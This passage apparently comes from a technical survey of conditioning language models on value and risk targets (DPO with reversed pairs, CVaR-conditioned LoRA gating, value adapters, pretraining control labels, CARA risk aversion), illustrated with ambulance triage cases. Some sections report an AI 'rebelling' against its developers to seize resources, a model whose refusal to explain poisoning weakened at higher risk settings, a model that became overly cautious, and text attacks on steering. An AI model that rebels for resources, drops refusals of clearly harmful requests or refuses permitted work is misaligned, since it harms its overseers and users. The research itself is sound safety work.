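A possible fix, based on the earlier calculation, is to include each pair for the other nine values in both orders, in equal numbers and with the same prompt. The best margin is then zero, so the two statements keep the relative probability they had under the reference model. Nie and colleagues didn't try this.

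In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, strengthening a value worked much less well than weakening it. Average shifts in the intended direction were 0.6 to 3.6 points for strengthening and 5.0 to 18.3 for weakening. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room for an increase. A model trained on reversed pairs may likewise respond to one end of an attribute's range and hardly at all to the other, so developers should report results for high and low targets separately.

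The wording of the value statements also affected the results. Lowering conformity changed the survey ratings but moved moral judgments slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Most of the conformity statements described restraint, such as following rules. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the average shift went from −3.6 to +3.6 points for Falcon, −2.4 to +2.8 for Llama and −3.0 to +2.0 for Qwen. Rewriting the statements for other values to describe restraint instead of action weakened their effect. Protocol focus is the triage attribute most exposed to this problem, so its training examples should describe what the medic does as well as which rule the medic respects.

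In text-based adventure games, models scored lower in all three cases when trained to value achievement less. Training them to value power less had mixed effects, probably because the statements about power concerned legitimate authority and wealth, whereas the games recorded harmful power-seeking.

### How the training fails and how to tell

The overall loss can look normal even when the model has a problem. The table lists made-up log-ratios for one reversed pair with β = 0.1, with the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second.

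| What is happening | High target | Low target | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training works | +2, −3 | +2, −3 | 0.474 |
| The model ignores the target | +2, −3 | −3, +2 | 0.724 |
| Both answers lose probability | −4, −9 | −4, −9 | 0.474 |
| The setting overshoots | +2, −58 | +2, −58 | 0.002 |

A model that ignores the target favors the same option whatever the user asks. Further training on balanced pairs would pull its average loss on them back to 0.693, so the log would show that loss staying flat near 0.693 while the loss on other records keeps falling. In a test, a model that always gives the same answer and a model that guesses can both have an alignment accuracy of 50%. They can be told apart by counting the reversed pairs in which the model gets both answers right, which is about 25% for a model that guesses and none for a model with a fixed answer. Another check is to swap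 the targets in the test prompts, which should make a model that uses them get nearly every reversed pair wrong.

A model may give similar answers at all settings because it has had too little training. The model of Gupta and colleagues did this after one pass through the summarization data, and further passes spread its answers out considerably. The choice of training weights can also cause the problem. When the researchers mostly drew nearly equal weights for the summaries, the answers bunched around a single trade-off.

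**DPO can make both answers less probable.** The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so log-ratios of −4 and −9 produce the same loss as +2 and −3. But at −4, the chosen answer is less than 2% as probable as it was under the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers that describe this tendency, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both answers also falls on test data.

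*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the problem to the logarithm. If the chosen answer has probability 0.6 and the rejected one 0.01, raising the first by 0.005 increases its log-probability by only 0.008, while lowering the second by the same amount reduces its log-probability by 0.69. Lowering the rejected answer's probability therefore reduces the loss much more. If both answers become less likely, the lost probability goes to other responses, which in triage might be a refusal, a third plan or nonsense.

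Chosen answers are more likely to lose probability when they are similar to the rejected ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair works as intended but also raises the probability of answers that resemble the chosen one. The paper suggests that this spillover may be why chosen answers lose probability in larger datasets. "Treat the thief first" and "treat the other person first" share most of their words, so lowering the probability of one could easily lower the probability of the other.

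The margin between the two log-probabilities can grow even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, so developers need to log each one separately. They also need to let the model write freely in some tests and count the responses that choose neither option, because comparing only the probabilities of two fixed answers would not reveal the problem. One common remedy is to add the supervised loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which directly penalizes the model if that answer becomes less probable.

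DPO training can overshoot the attribute value a user requests. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it. At a margin of 0.5, the gradient with respect to the margin is still three-quarters as large as at the start. A small β increases the effect of a given margin on behavior. The loss of Ren and colleagues is lowest at a margin of log(*w*/(1 − *w*)) for a weight *w*, and dividing this margin by β gives the change in log-odds between the two options. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 58, and a weight of 0.7 multiplies them by about 4,800. With β = 1, the same weights would multiply the odds by only 1.5 and 2.3. A user who moves the setting slightly past the middle could therefore get nearly the same behavior as at the extreme.

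In the training log, the margins are very large and the loss is close to zero. In tests, intermediate settings behave like extreme ones, or a high moral-desert target leads the model to treat a deserving patient's sprained wrist before a thief's life-threatening wound. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when they sampled mostly extreme weights for the helpful-and-harmless task, as their model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two.

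Developers can raise β, stop training earlier, or add cases in which urgency should outweigh merit even at the highest setting. Ren and colleagues also offer a correction that requires no retraining. They prove that dividing all the learned log-ratios by a number *c* gives the best model for a penalty *c* times as large. For example, halving +2 and −3 gives +1 and −1.5, the values the same data would have produced with β = 0.2. They confirmed the rule on a search-ranking task. Applying it to a language model means running the reference model alongside the trained one and blending their outputs, which is exact for a one-token answer but only approximate for longer text.

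**Conflicting attributes.** In the ambulance case, swapping the robber for the clerk might score 0.9 on moral desert and 0.2 on continuing care, while keeping the robber scores 0.3 and 0.8. A user who asks for levels of 0.9 and 0.8 is equally far from both options, so a random tie-break or a rounding error decides the label. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) points out that one model generally can't maximize every preference at once, and training can get stuck in a cautious compromise when reaching a better trade-off would require making one objective temporarily worse.

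*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* identifies two causes of poor steering between helpfulness and harmlessness. First, training updates for different preference settings can conflict, which leaves the model's behavior fragmented across settings. Second, weighted sums can't reach some trade-offs. Suppose three plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two attributes. With any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two plans totals at least 0.5, so the balanced plan, at 0.45, never wins. A user who states levels instead of weights can ask for 0.45 on both attributes and get it. In the paper's experiments, fixing only one of the two causes was not enough.

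In the log, conflict appears as one attribute's loss rising while another's falls, which an average over attributes hides. In tests, accuracy is high when the user sets one attribute and drops when the user sets two that conflict. The number of settings to test grows quickly with the number of attributes. With weights that sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two attributes have 11 possible settings and six have 3,003. *Panacea* (2024) trained one model on up to ten objectives and got good results by sampling settings at random, with extra emphasis on those that put all the weight on one objective. However, it predicts that the choice of settings will become a crucial problem as the number of objectives grows. For triage, a developer can test fewer settings by focusing on the pairs of attributes that most often favor different patients.

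## Where the target value enters the model

Most methods described so far put the target value in the prompt as text. A developer can also feed the value to a small network that adjusts the model's weights, or train a separate adapter for each target. A larger change is to label the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The choice affects the cost of training, how finely users can set a value, and how easily other text in the prompt can override the setting.

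| Where the target enters | Cost | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or numbers in the prompt | Nothing extra, or one training run | Coarse without training, better with it | Other text in the prompt competes with it |
| A learned input that mixes small sets of weights | One training run and about 1% more parameters | Any level within the trained range | Users need a model built to accept it |
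| A separate adapter per target | One training run per target | Usually on or off | Adapters can interfere when combined |
| Labels from pretraining | Labeling a huge body of text and training a new model | Many concepts, at adjustable strength | The developer must choose the labels before training |

### Words and numbers in the prompt

Words such as "slightly" are the easiest way to state a level, but a model may not distinguish between them. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gave Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, a resource-allocation task whose instruction included one of ten intensity words. Over 6,620 runs, the ten words produced only five different median allocations, and four of the weaker words produced the same one. The differences disappeared as the system neared capacity.

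Without training for it, language models don't reliably follow numeric targets. *TEMPER* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 to express six emotions at intensities of 1/5, 3/5 and 5/5. In each model, only three of the six rose steadily with the requested number. Joy fell instead, with a classifier's detection rate dropping from 39.7% to 34.4% for Llama and from 76.0% to 69.0% for DeepSeek.

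In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow weights given in the prompt. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, puts a weight for each objective before the question, such as 0.3 for humor and 0.7 for helpfulness. It uses reinforcement learning with one reward model per objective and 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

The training objective combines the sum of the rewards, weighted by the requested numbers, with a penalty for average rewards that are too far from those numbers. If a user requests (0.3, 0.7) and the average rewards are (0.6, 0.5), the mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.04)/2 = 0.065, and the penalty is the amount by which this error exceeds a threshold. The algorithm keeps adjusting the balance between the two parts so that each update improves both where possible. Because the requested numbers are both weights and target levels, the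 method works best if the rewards are on a scale comparable to the weights.

This method can train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single workstation graphics card. Reward models judged all the outputs in the tests. Eleven settings form 55 pairs, and the model put every pair in the requested order on both of its tasks, humor against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. RiC, an earlier supervised method that also puts numbers in the prompt, got about six of the 55 pairs wrong on the humor task. But averaging the weights of one specialist model per objective gave only one wrong pair across both tasks, so the ordering is weak evidence for the new method. The new method had a clearer advantage in the range and quality of the trade-offs it reached, scoring 14.2 against at most 6.8 for the other methods on the humor task, though only 10.2 against 9.3 on the harmlessness task.

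The model also handled weights that weren't used in training, but these all lay between weights that were. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the standard objective for a model like this is its expected performance over the preferences drawn in training, and a model with a high average can still behave poorly at a few settings.

### Conditional value-at-risk

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares putting the target in the prompt with feeding it to the weights. The target is a risk level, α, which determines how much of the training focuses on the model's worst answers.

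A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes their average score, which lets good answers make up for an occasional terrible one. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average score of the worst fraction α of the answers. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at α = 0.2 it includes only the worst fifth of answers, so a lower α makes the objective more cautious.

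Suppose two models each answer a question about drug doses ten times, and a scorer rates the safety of every answer.

| Model | Scores | Average | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8, −2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3.3 | −0.4 | −5.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Model A is better on average, but Model B is better at both of the lower levels because it never gives a dangerous answer.

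For training, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*Z*) = max<sub>η</sub> { η − (1/α) E[max(η − *Z*, 0)] }

Here *Z* is the score of an answer and η is a threshold. For Model A at α = 0.2, only one answer scores below a threshold of −2, and it does so by 6 points. The average shortfall over the ten answers is therefore 0.6. Dividing by 0.2 gives 3, so the result is −2 − 3 = −5, as in the table. A threshold of 3 would give −6, which is lower, so it is not the maximum.

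The formula counts every answer above the threshold the same, so training does not reward improving an answer that is already above it. For an answer below the threshold, the factor 1/α multiplies the shortfall by 10 when α is 0.1 and by about 1.1 when α is 0.9.

### One model for many risk levels

An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, trains a model for one fixed level. Liu and colleagues instead draw a level at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each training prompt. In each training step, the model writes 32 answers to each of eight prompts, at that prompt's level. A learned scorer rates the answers, with a deduction for drifting from the original model. A small network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and the level, and training updates this network and the language model together.

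The level enters through a second small network, called a gating network. The model has five sets of LoRA matrices in its attention layers, the parts that relate the words of a text to one another. The gating network turns the level into five positive numbers that sum to one, and these determine how much of each set to add:

*W*(α) = *W* + *s* Σ<sub>k</sub> *m*<sub>k</sub>(α) *B*<sub>k</sub>*A*<sub>k</sub>

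*W* is an original weight matrix, *B*<sub>k</sub>*A*<sub>k</sub> is the change from set *k*, *m*<sub>k</sub> is its mixing weight, and *s* is a fixed scale. A level of 0.1 might give mixing weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. The network has to learn this mapping because equal steps in α don't have equal effects. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the factor on each shortfall, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces it by only a ninth.

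The main experiments use Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and is tiny even compared with the small models discussed earlier. The five sets and the gating network increase its parameter count by 1.05%, and training takes 1.08 times as long as training for one fixed level. For a version with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures are 0.71% and 1.25 times.

The researchers tested levels that the model had not seen in training. On Safe-RLHF, a dataset for reducing harmful responses, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and averaged the lowest scores (the lowest 13 at level 0.2). Higher scores mean safer answers.

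| Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Mixing the outputs of separate models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| One model trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separately trained model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

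One conditioned model did practically as well as a separate model for each level. The largest gap was 0.04, while scores typically varied by about 0.2 between training runs. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B at level 0.2, where prompting scored 1.10, mixing 7.26, the conditioned model 8.68 and separate models 8.63.

Prompting scored low, but it was the only method not trained against the scorer. A better test of putting the target in the prompt is the version that received the same training as the other methods, with the level written in the prompt. It generally did worse than the versions that feed the level to the weights, at both 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Such small models may be bad at interpreting a number in a sentence, so the gap could shrink in a stronger model.

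A more basic problem with mixing the outputs of separate models is that asking for a moderate response can mostly produce extreme ones. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of the time, a permissive one answers directly 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. The mixing method takes a geometric average of their probabilities. Halfway between the two models, the balanced answer has a probability of only about 5%, and the rest is split evenly between refusing and answering directly.

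### How much the risk setting changes

The Safe-RLHF scores are weaker evidence of steering than they appear. They rise from left to right even for the original model, because including more answers gives the worst ones less weight. The model trained only at 0.1 also scores within 0.06 of the conditioned model at every level, so a developer could leave the setting at 0.1 and lose almost nothing on this measure.

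Another test isolates the effect of the setting by always scoring the worst fifth of the answers. The score was 8.55 with the setting at 0.16, 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46. The setting clearly changes the model's behavior, but here a higher level mostly makes the worst answers worse. Users would presumably choose a higher level to get more helpful or varied answers, which the harmfulness score doesn't measure. A different task, writing positive film reviews, showed a possible benefit. At level 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained only at 0.1 scored 0.79, though scores varied by at least 0.2 between runs.

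Varying the number of LoRA sets gives another estimate of what conditioning adds. With only one set, the mixing weight is always 1, so the level can't affect the answer. That model scored 7.34 at level 0.2, compared with 8.54 for five sets. Some of the difference may come from the extra parameters, but going from five sets to 16 raised the score only to 8.57.

All these results come from learned scorers, with no human ratings. As a cross-check, Liu and colleagues had a different model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of the answers. At level 0.2, its ratings favored the separately trained models over the conditioned one in 56.4% of comparisons, a larger gap than with the original scorer.

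CVaR here concerns the spread of the model's own answers and does not directly concern how the model chooses between gambles. In the case of the six casualties, the medic cares about how many people survive under each plan, whereas CVaR is calculated from the scores of the replies the model might write. A model that always recommends the riskier plan, treating all six together, has the same CVaR at every level because all its replies get the same score. Lowering α would change that recommendation only if the scorer penalized it. A developer who wants a model to weigh risks as a cautious medic does needs different training data.

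The setting can also weaken refusals. When asked how to make a poison to kill a boss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model firmly refused at level 0.2. At 0.8, its answer still described the request as illegal but added that any attempt to make a lethal poison should be professionally supervised. Liu and colleagues recommend that high-stakes applications restrict users to a validated range of levels.

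### A separate adapter for each value

If each value has its own adapter, no single set of weights has to learn every target. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compares its 19 adapters with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it generates text. The adapters and vectors come from the same pairs of contrasting answers, and the main tests use Llama 3.1 8B.

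A questionnaire gives each person a score for each of 19 values, relative to that person's own average. For each question the person asks, a classifier rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each value's score by its relevance rating and applies the two values with the highest products. Suppose a person scores 1.5 on tradition, 1.0 on security and 0.8 on achievement, and asks whether to leave a stable job for a start-up. If the relevance ratings are 0, 1 and 1, the system selects security and achievement, even though tradition is the person's strongest value.

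The tests used 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the corresponding profile. GPT-4o scored the logic of each response from 1 to 5.

| Method | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
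| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The trained adapters alone were barely better than naming the selected values in the prompt. Combining the two worked much better than either. This may be partly because the prompt also names relevant values that the person cares less about, while the adapters only strengthen the selected ones.

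The best method scored 0.59 points lower on logic than no personalization. Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.10 to 3.88. In a separate study, people rated how strongly responses expressed the selected values, and prompting raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. That study didn't include adapters, so the evidence that adapters express values better comes only from the automatic rater.

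Values such as power and achievement were the hardest to steer toward with every method. The researchers suspect that these values conflict with the model's helpful and cautious defaults. If so, other attributes that conflict with them, such as low fairness in triage, may also need more training than most.

Adapters also give the user little control over degree. Each one is trained to push toward a value, but its training doesn't define what a 30% push would be. When two values apply, the system adds both adapters, which assumes that their effects are independent. Adapters for conflicting values could partly cancel out, and in triage the cases where values conflict matter most. Activation steering has similar limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering methods usually managed broad concepts but mostly struggled with fine-grained requirements, even when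 they sacrificed general quality.

A network that predicts adapters could remove the need to train one for every target. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) applied this approach to writing style. For authors outside the training data, the predicted adapters raised a style score by 8.5 points over the unadapted model and lowered the preference rate by 1.9 points. A single shared adapter, given samples of the author's text, imitated style better, but its preference rate was only 39.0%. The gating network of Liu and colleagues takes a similar but simpler approach, blending five existing sets of weights instead of predicting new ones. Style is much easier to infer from examples than a medic's view of moral desert, which may show up in only a few of the medic's decisions.

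### Labels from the start of pretraining

In an ordinary model, the user's setting and the case description arrive through the same input, so one can interfere with the other. If a casualty report is full of anger at the thief, the model might treat the thief last even when the user has asked it to ignore moral merit. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this interference by giving the model a separate control channel from the start of pretraining.

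Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers started with 65,536 features from one of Google's Gemma models, removed poor ones and grouped similar ones, which left 844 labels. They split the pretraining text into passages of roughly 256 tokens and recorded which labels were present in each. A separate part of the model, the encoder, reads a selection of labels that are present in or absent from the coming passage. The part that generates text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.

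The model learns to use the labels because they contain information about the next passage that the earlier text doesn't. To make the labels more useful, the researchers also spliced documents together, which made the earlier text less predictive of what comes next. When generating text, the model predicts labels for its own next passage, and the user steers it by shifting those labels toward a chosen concept.

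The researchers trained the resulting model, Mancelle-3B, on 500 billion tokens. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, on conversations that taught it to follow a concept named in the prompt. Without interference, the fine-tuned Pythia expressed the requested concepts more strongly than Mancelle did.

Mancelle's separate channel made its steering harder to undo with added text. Against suffixes written and refined by another language model, Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score, the fine-tuned Pythia kept 85%, and prompting alone on Qwen2.5 3B kept 26%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke the steering for 2 of 37 concepts on Mancelle and 21 of 47 on the fine-tuned Pythia. The strongest attacks on the input optimized it numerically instead of using ordinary words. Under these, Mancelle kept at least 81% of its score, while the Pythia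 models trained to follow the prompt kept 33% to 42%. Attacks that write directly into a model's internal activity weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened the other methods, so the separate channel mainly protects against attacks through text.

This robustness takes a lot of computing. Labeling used only 5% to 10% of the computing budget because the model trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times, but Castillo and colleagues estimate that with fresh text throughout, labeling would take about half as much computing as pretraining. Mancelle also scored 35.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 38.6% for a fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5 3B. The researchers attribute the small gap with Pythia to the repeated text, and Qwen had far more training data.

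A developer also has to choose the labels before pretraining begins. The 844 labels are meant to be broad enough that users can describe a new concept by combining them. A learned translator turns a one-sentence description into such a combination, but its output had a similarity of only 0.41 (1 would be a perfect match) to combinations fitted from examples. The tests measured only whether a concept appeared in the text, not whether a value determined a decision.

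Few triage developers could afford to pretrain a model for this purpose. Fine-tuning on prompts seems to provide some of the same resistance, since the fine-tuned Pythia was much more resistant than the prompted Qwen, although the two models differ in many other ways. A developer could try to increase this resistance by including training cases in which the description argues against the target, such as an angry report about the thief paired with a request to ignore merit.

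## Training attitudes to risk

The conditional value-at-risk setting of Liu and colleagues doesn't directly control how a model chooses between plans with uncertain results. Economists describe this attitude to risk with a utility function. If its graph flattens as outcomes improve, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so the decision-maker will give up some expected money for a surer result. A straight line describes a risk-neutral decision-maker, and a steepening curve describes a risk-seeking one.

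### Constant absolute risk aversion

The most detailed training studies use a curve called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

*u*(*x*) = −e<sup>−α*x*</sup>

Here *x* is a change in wealth, and the coefficient α sets how quickly the curve flattens. The certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is the sure amount that the decision-maker considers exactly as good as the gamble:

CE(*X*) = −(1/α) ln E[e<sup>−α*X*</sup>]

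Dhoot and colleagues work through the example of a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with α at 0.01 per dollar. The expected value of e<sup>−0.01*X*</sup> is 0.5 × e<sup>−1</sup> + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, so the flip is worth −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. A decision-maker with this α takes the flip over a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39, even though the flip pays $50 on average. Changing α changes the value of the flip.

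| Coefficient per dollar | Value of the coin flip |
|---|---|
| −0.01 (risk-seeking) | $62 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | $50 |
| 0.001 | $49 |
| 0.01 | $38 |
| 0.1 | $7 |

A scale like this has a neutral midpoint, which a simple high-or-low target lacks. It also makes it easy to produce reversed pairs, in which the same question has opposite answers under two targets. At 0.01 the flip beats a sure $30, but at 0.02 it is worth only $28.

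"Constant" means the decision-maker's existing wealth makes no difference. Under a square-root curve, the same flip is worth $25 to someone with nothing and $49.94 to someone with $10,000. Under CARA it is worth $38 to both, so a developer can label a choice correctly without knowing what else the model owns or expects to receive.

Under CARA, a gamble that pays nothing with probability *q* also can't be worth more than −(1/α) ln *q*, however large the prize. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a 50% chance of a billion dollars is worth about $69, and a 90% chance about $230.

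AI safety researchers are interested in CARA largely because of this limit. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AIs have CARA over the money, computing power and other resources they control. An AI with the wrong goals might rebel against its developers to seize vast resources, but with CARA it would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating. The proposal therefore requires the AI to keep the same attitude to risk in every situation, unlike a steerable model, whose user can change that attitude.

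### From small stakes to enormous ones

Developers can afford to use real payments in training only if they are small, but a choice about rebelling would involve enormous payoffs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether caution learned with small prizes carries over to very large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with astronomically large prizes. The "cooperate" option offered a good chance of a moderate payoff, and the "rebel" option a smaller chance of a far larger one.

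Before training, the model chose to cooperate 2.45% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to about 65%, supervised fine-tuning that included tied options to 67%, and DPO to 46%. Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 preprint gives higher figures, about 70% for both kinds of supervised fine-tuning and 52% for DPO. The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and other Qwen sizes and Gemma and Llama models showed a similar pattern.

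That is a large effect from small gambles, but the researchers don't consider it reliable enough for a failsafe. If a model cooperates in 70% of cases and each choice is independent, it has about an 83% chance of rebelling at least once in five choices.

Large prizes also make the test easier in one respect. Beyond several hundred dollars, the CARA curve at 0.01 is almost flat, so the right answer hardly depends on how large the prize is. A model that learned only to pick the option with the better odds would get many of the questions right. But it would also turn down good bets at low stakes, so these studies test separately for excessive caution.

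Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to score written reasoning. It scored risk-averse reasoning higher than risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs, which suggests that recognizing the right attitude is much easier than acting on it.

### Teaching caution through a character

For character training, Dhoot and colleagues use a written self-description of 8 to 13 traits instead of labeled gambles. One trait is that money and other assets have steeply diminishing value for the model, and another includes the CARA formula with a coefficient of 0.01.

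The teacher and the student share base weights. The teacher runs with the adapter off and the description in its system prompt, while the student runs with the adapter on and no description. At each training step, the student writes four answers to each of 32 prompts. For every token in those answers, the method compares the student's probability with the teacher's, then updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After 500 steps, the student should behave as though the description were in its prompt.

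The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models this way and compared them with models trained using Zhang and colleagues' methods. The comparison first used ordinary menus of gambles at medium, high and astronomical stakes. The researchers then changed the format by placing the decision within a longer task, requiring a software command, giving probabilities only in words, or asking the model to divide a budget. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched CARA at 0.01, for the best of 12 descriptions and the best of three methods that train on gambles.

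| Model | Menus: before | Menus: character | Menus: gambles | Changed formats: before | Changed formats: character | Changed formats: gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 53.7 | 69.1 | 55.3 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 28.1 | 95.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 52.6 | 75.0 | 82.9 |

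Character training worked far better for Gemma than for Qwen on menus, although all four models reached 85% to 88% when the prompt included the description. When the format changed, the Qwen models did very well and beat every model trained on gambles.

The instructions may explain part of this reversal. The menu test included an instruction to think briefly and return only the option's label, but the changed formats did not. One of the traits calls for writing out the calculation before choosing. When dividing a budget, the trained Qwen models typically wrote 2,500 to 3,900 tokens, so they may have needed space to calculate. If so, a model that seems risk-averse when it has room to reason could become much less cautious when a user, such as a medic, asks for a one-word answer.

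For all four models, the description "I am risk-averse" worked better than a procedure such as "whenever a decision touches my resources, I start by...". For Gemma-4-31B, with no worked examples and no table of utilities, this change in wording raised the score on menus from 56% to 83%. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

### Too much caution

The 75% for Gemma-4-31B on changed formats is the average of three perfect scores and a zero. The zero came from the task of dividing a budget, where the model put nothing into the gamble in all 64 cases, although the right share was between 8% and 69%. It typically answered these questions in two tokens, without calculating anything. It also failed all 64 items in a separate test where the favorable gamble was correct. The untrained model passed all of those items, and so did the model with the description in its prompt, so the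 description was sound and the excessive caution arose in training.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma, by contrast, became too cautious from the description alone. It got 58% of the favorable gambles right with the description in the prompt and 59% after training.

Another set of menus offers the right answer alongside the option that someone ten times as risk-averse would choose. Gemma-4-31B's most successful description lowered its score on these menus from 82% to 61.5%. This measure is less reliable, because a risk-neutral decision-maker would also pick the "over-cautious" option in at least one of the questions. Still, a developer who looked only at the main menus would have chosen this version as the best of the 12.

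### A growing preference for immediate reward

Character training also affected a preference it didn't target, making the models more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. The table gives the percentage of such choices, averaged over the 12 risk-averse descriptions, and the percentages for two control characters. One control seeks risk, and the other is a small-town mineral enthusiast whose description doesn't mention risk.

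| Model | Before | Risk-averse | Mineral enthusiast | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 68.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9 | 71.7 | 52.7 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.6 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.1 | 25.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

For the Qwen models, training on the mineral enthusiast produced roughly half of the increase, so much of the shift seems to come from this kind of training in general. For the larger Gemma model, training on that character had no such effect, so the increase must come from the content about risk. One plausible reason is that later rewards are usually less certain, so a character who dislikes uncertainty also dislikes waiting. In triage, the same association could lead a cautious model to give the last unit of blood to the present patient when saving it for a later one would do more good.

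General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed. Preferences for power, survival and wealth moved less consistently than the preference for immediate reward.

### From a fixed attitude to a setting

Each of these projects trains one fixed attitude to risk. The control characters offer some evidence on whether character training could instead produce a model whose attitude can be adjusted. Dhoot and colleagues wrote the risk-neutral and risk-seeking characters by revising a risk-averse description trait by trait. The table shows how often each version chose the cautious option on the main menus.

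| Model | Before | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 50.3% | 40.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 33.2% | 18.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 80.8% | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 66.8% | 10.7% | 3.0% |

The order is right for every model, but for Qwen3.8-27B the risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions are nearly the same. The menus don't separate these two attitudes well because both usually favor the option with the highest expected payoff. Yes-or-no questions about attitudes separate them better. Gemma-4-31B agreed with 51% of risk-seeking statements before training, 52% after training as the risk-neutral character and 96% after training as the risk-seeking one.

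A developer could therefore build a three-way switch from three adapters, but it would change more than the attitude to risk. The risk-seeking version of Gemma-4-31B chose power-seeking answers 52% of the time, down from 89%, and wealth-seeking answers 27% of the time, down from 81%. These drops may have occurred because its description forbids deceiving people or going around its operators in stronger terms than the risk-averse version's description does. For the switch to change only the attitude to risk, all the descriptions would need the same rules about honesty and authority.

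Making α continuously adjustable would need a different training procedure. The descriptions already call α "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me" and instruct the model to adopt any value its developer or operator specifies. But the student trained on 960 everyday situations that named no value of α, so it had no practice in adjusting to one, and the tests scored its answers against an α of 0.01.

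A developer could extend this method by drawing a new coefficient for each training prompt, putting it in the teacher's description, and giving the student only a short tag with the same number. The teacher would demonstrate the behavior for each coefficient, so nobody would have to relabel data. This would work only if the teacher responds correctly to different coefficients, which the developer can check by prompting it before training. Dhoot and colleagues did not train a model this way.

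### Financial risk and other kinds of risk

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* covers a wider range of attitudes. Wang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of six utility curves, including two CARA curves, one risk-seeking curve and one from prospect theory, which weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. After DPO, the six models they tested matched the target curve in 85% to 98% of choices between new pairs of lotteries. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in 32 of 36 comparisons.

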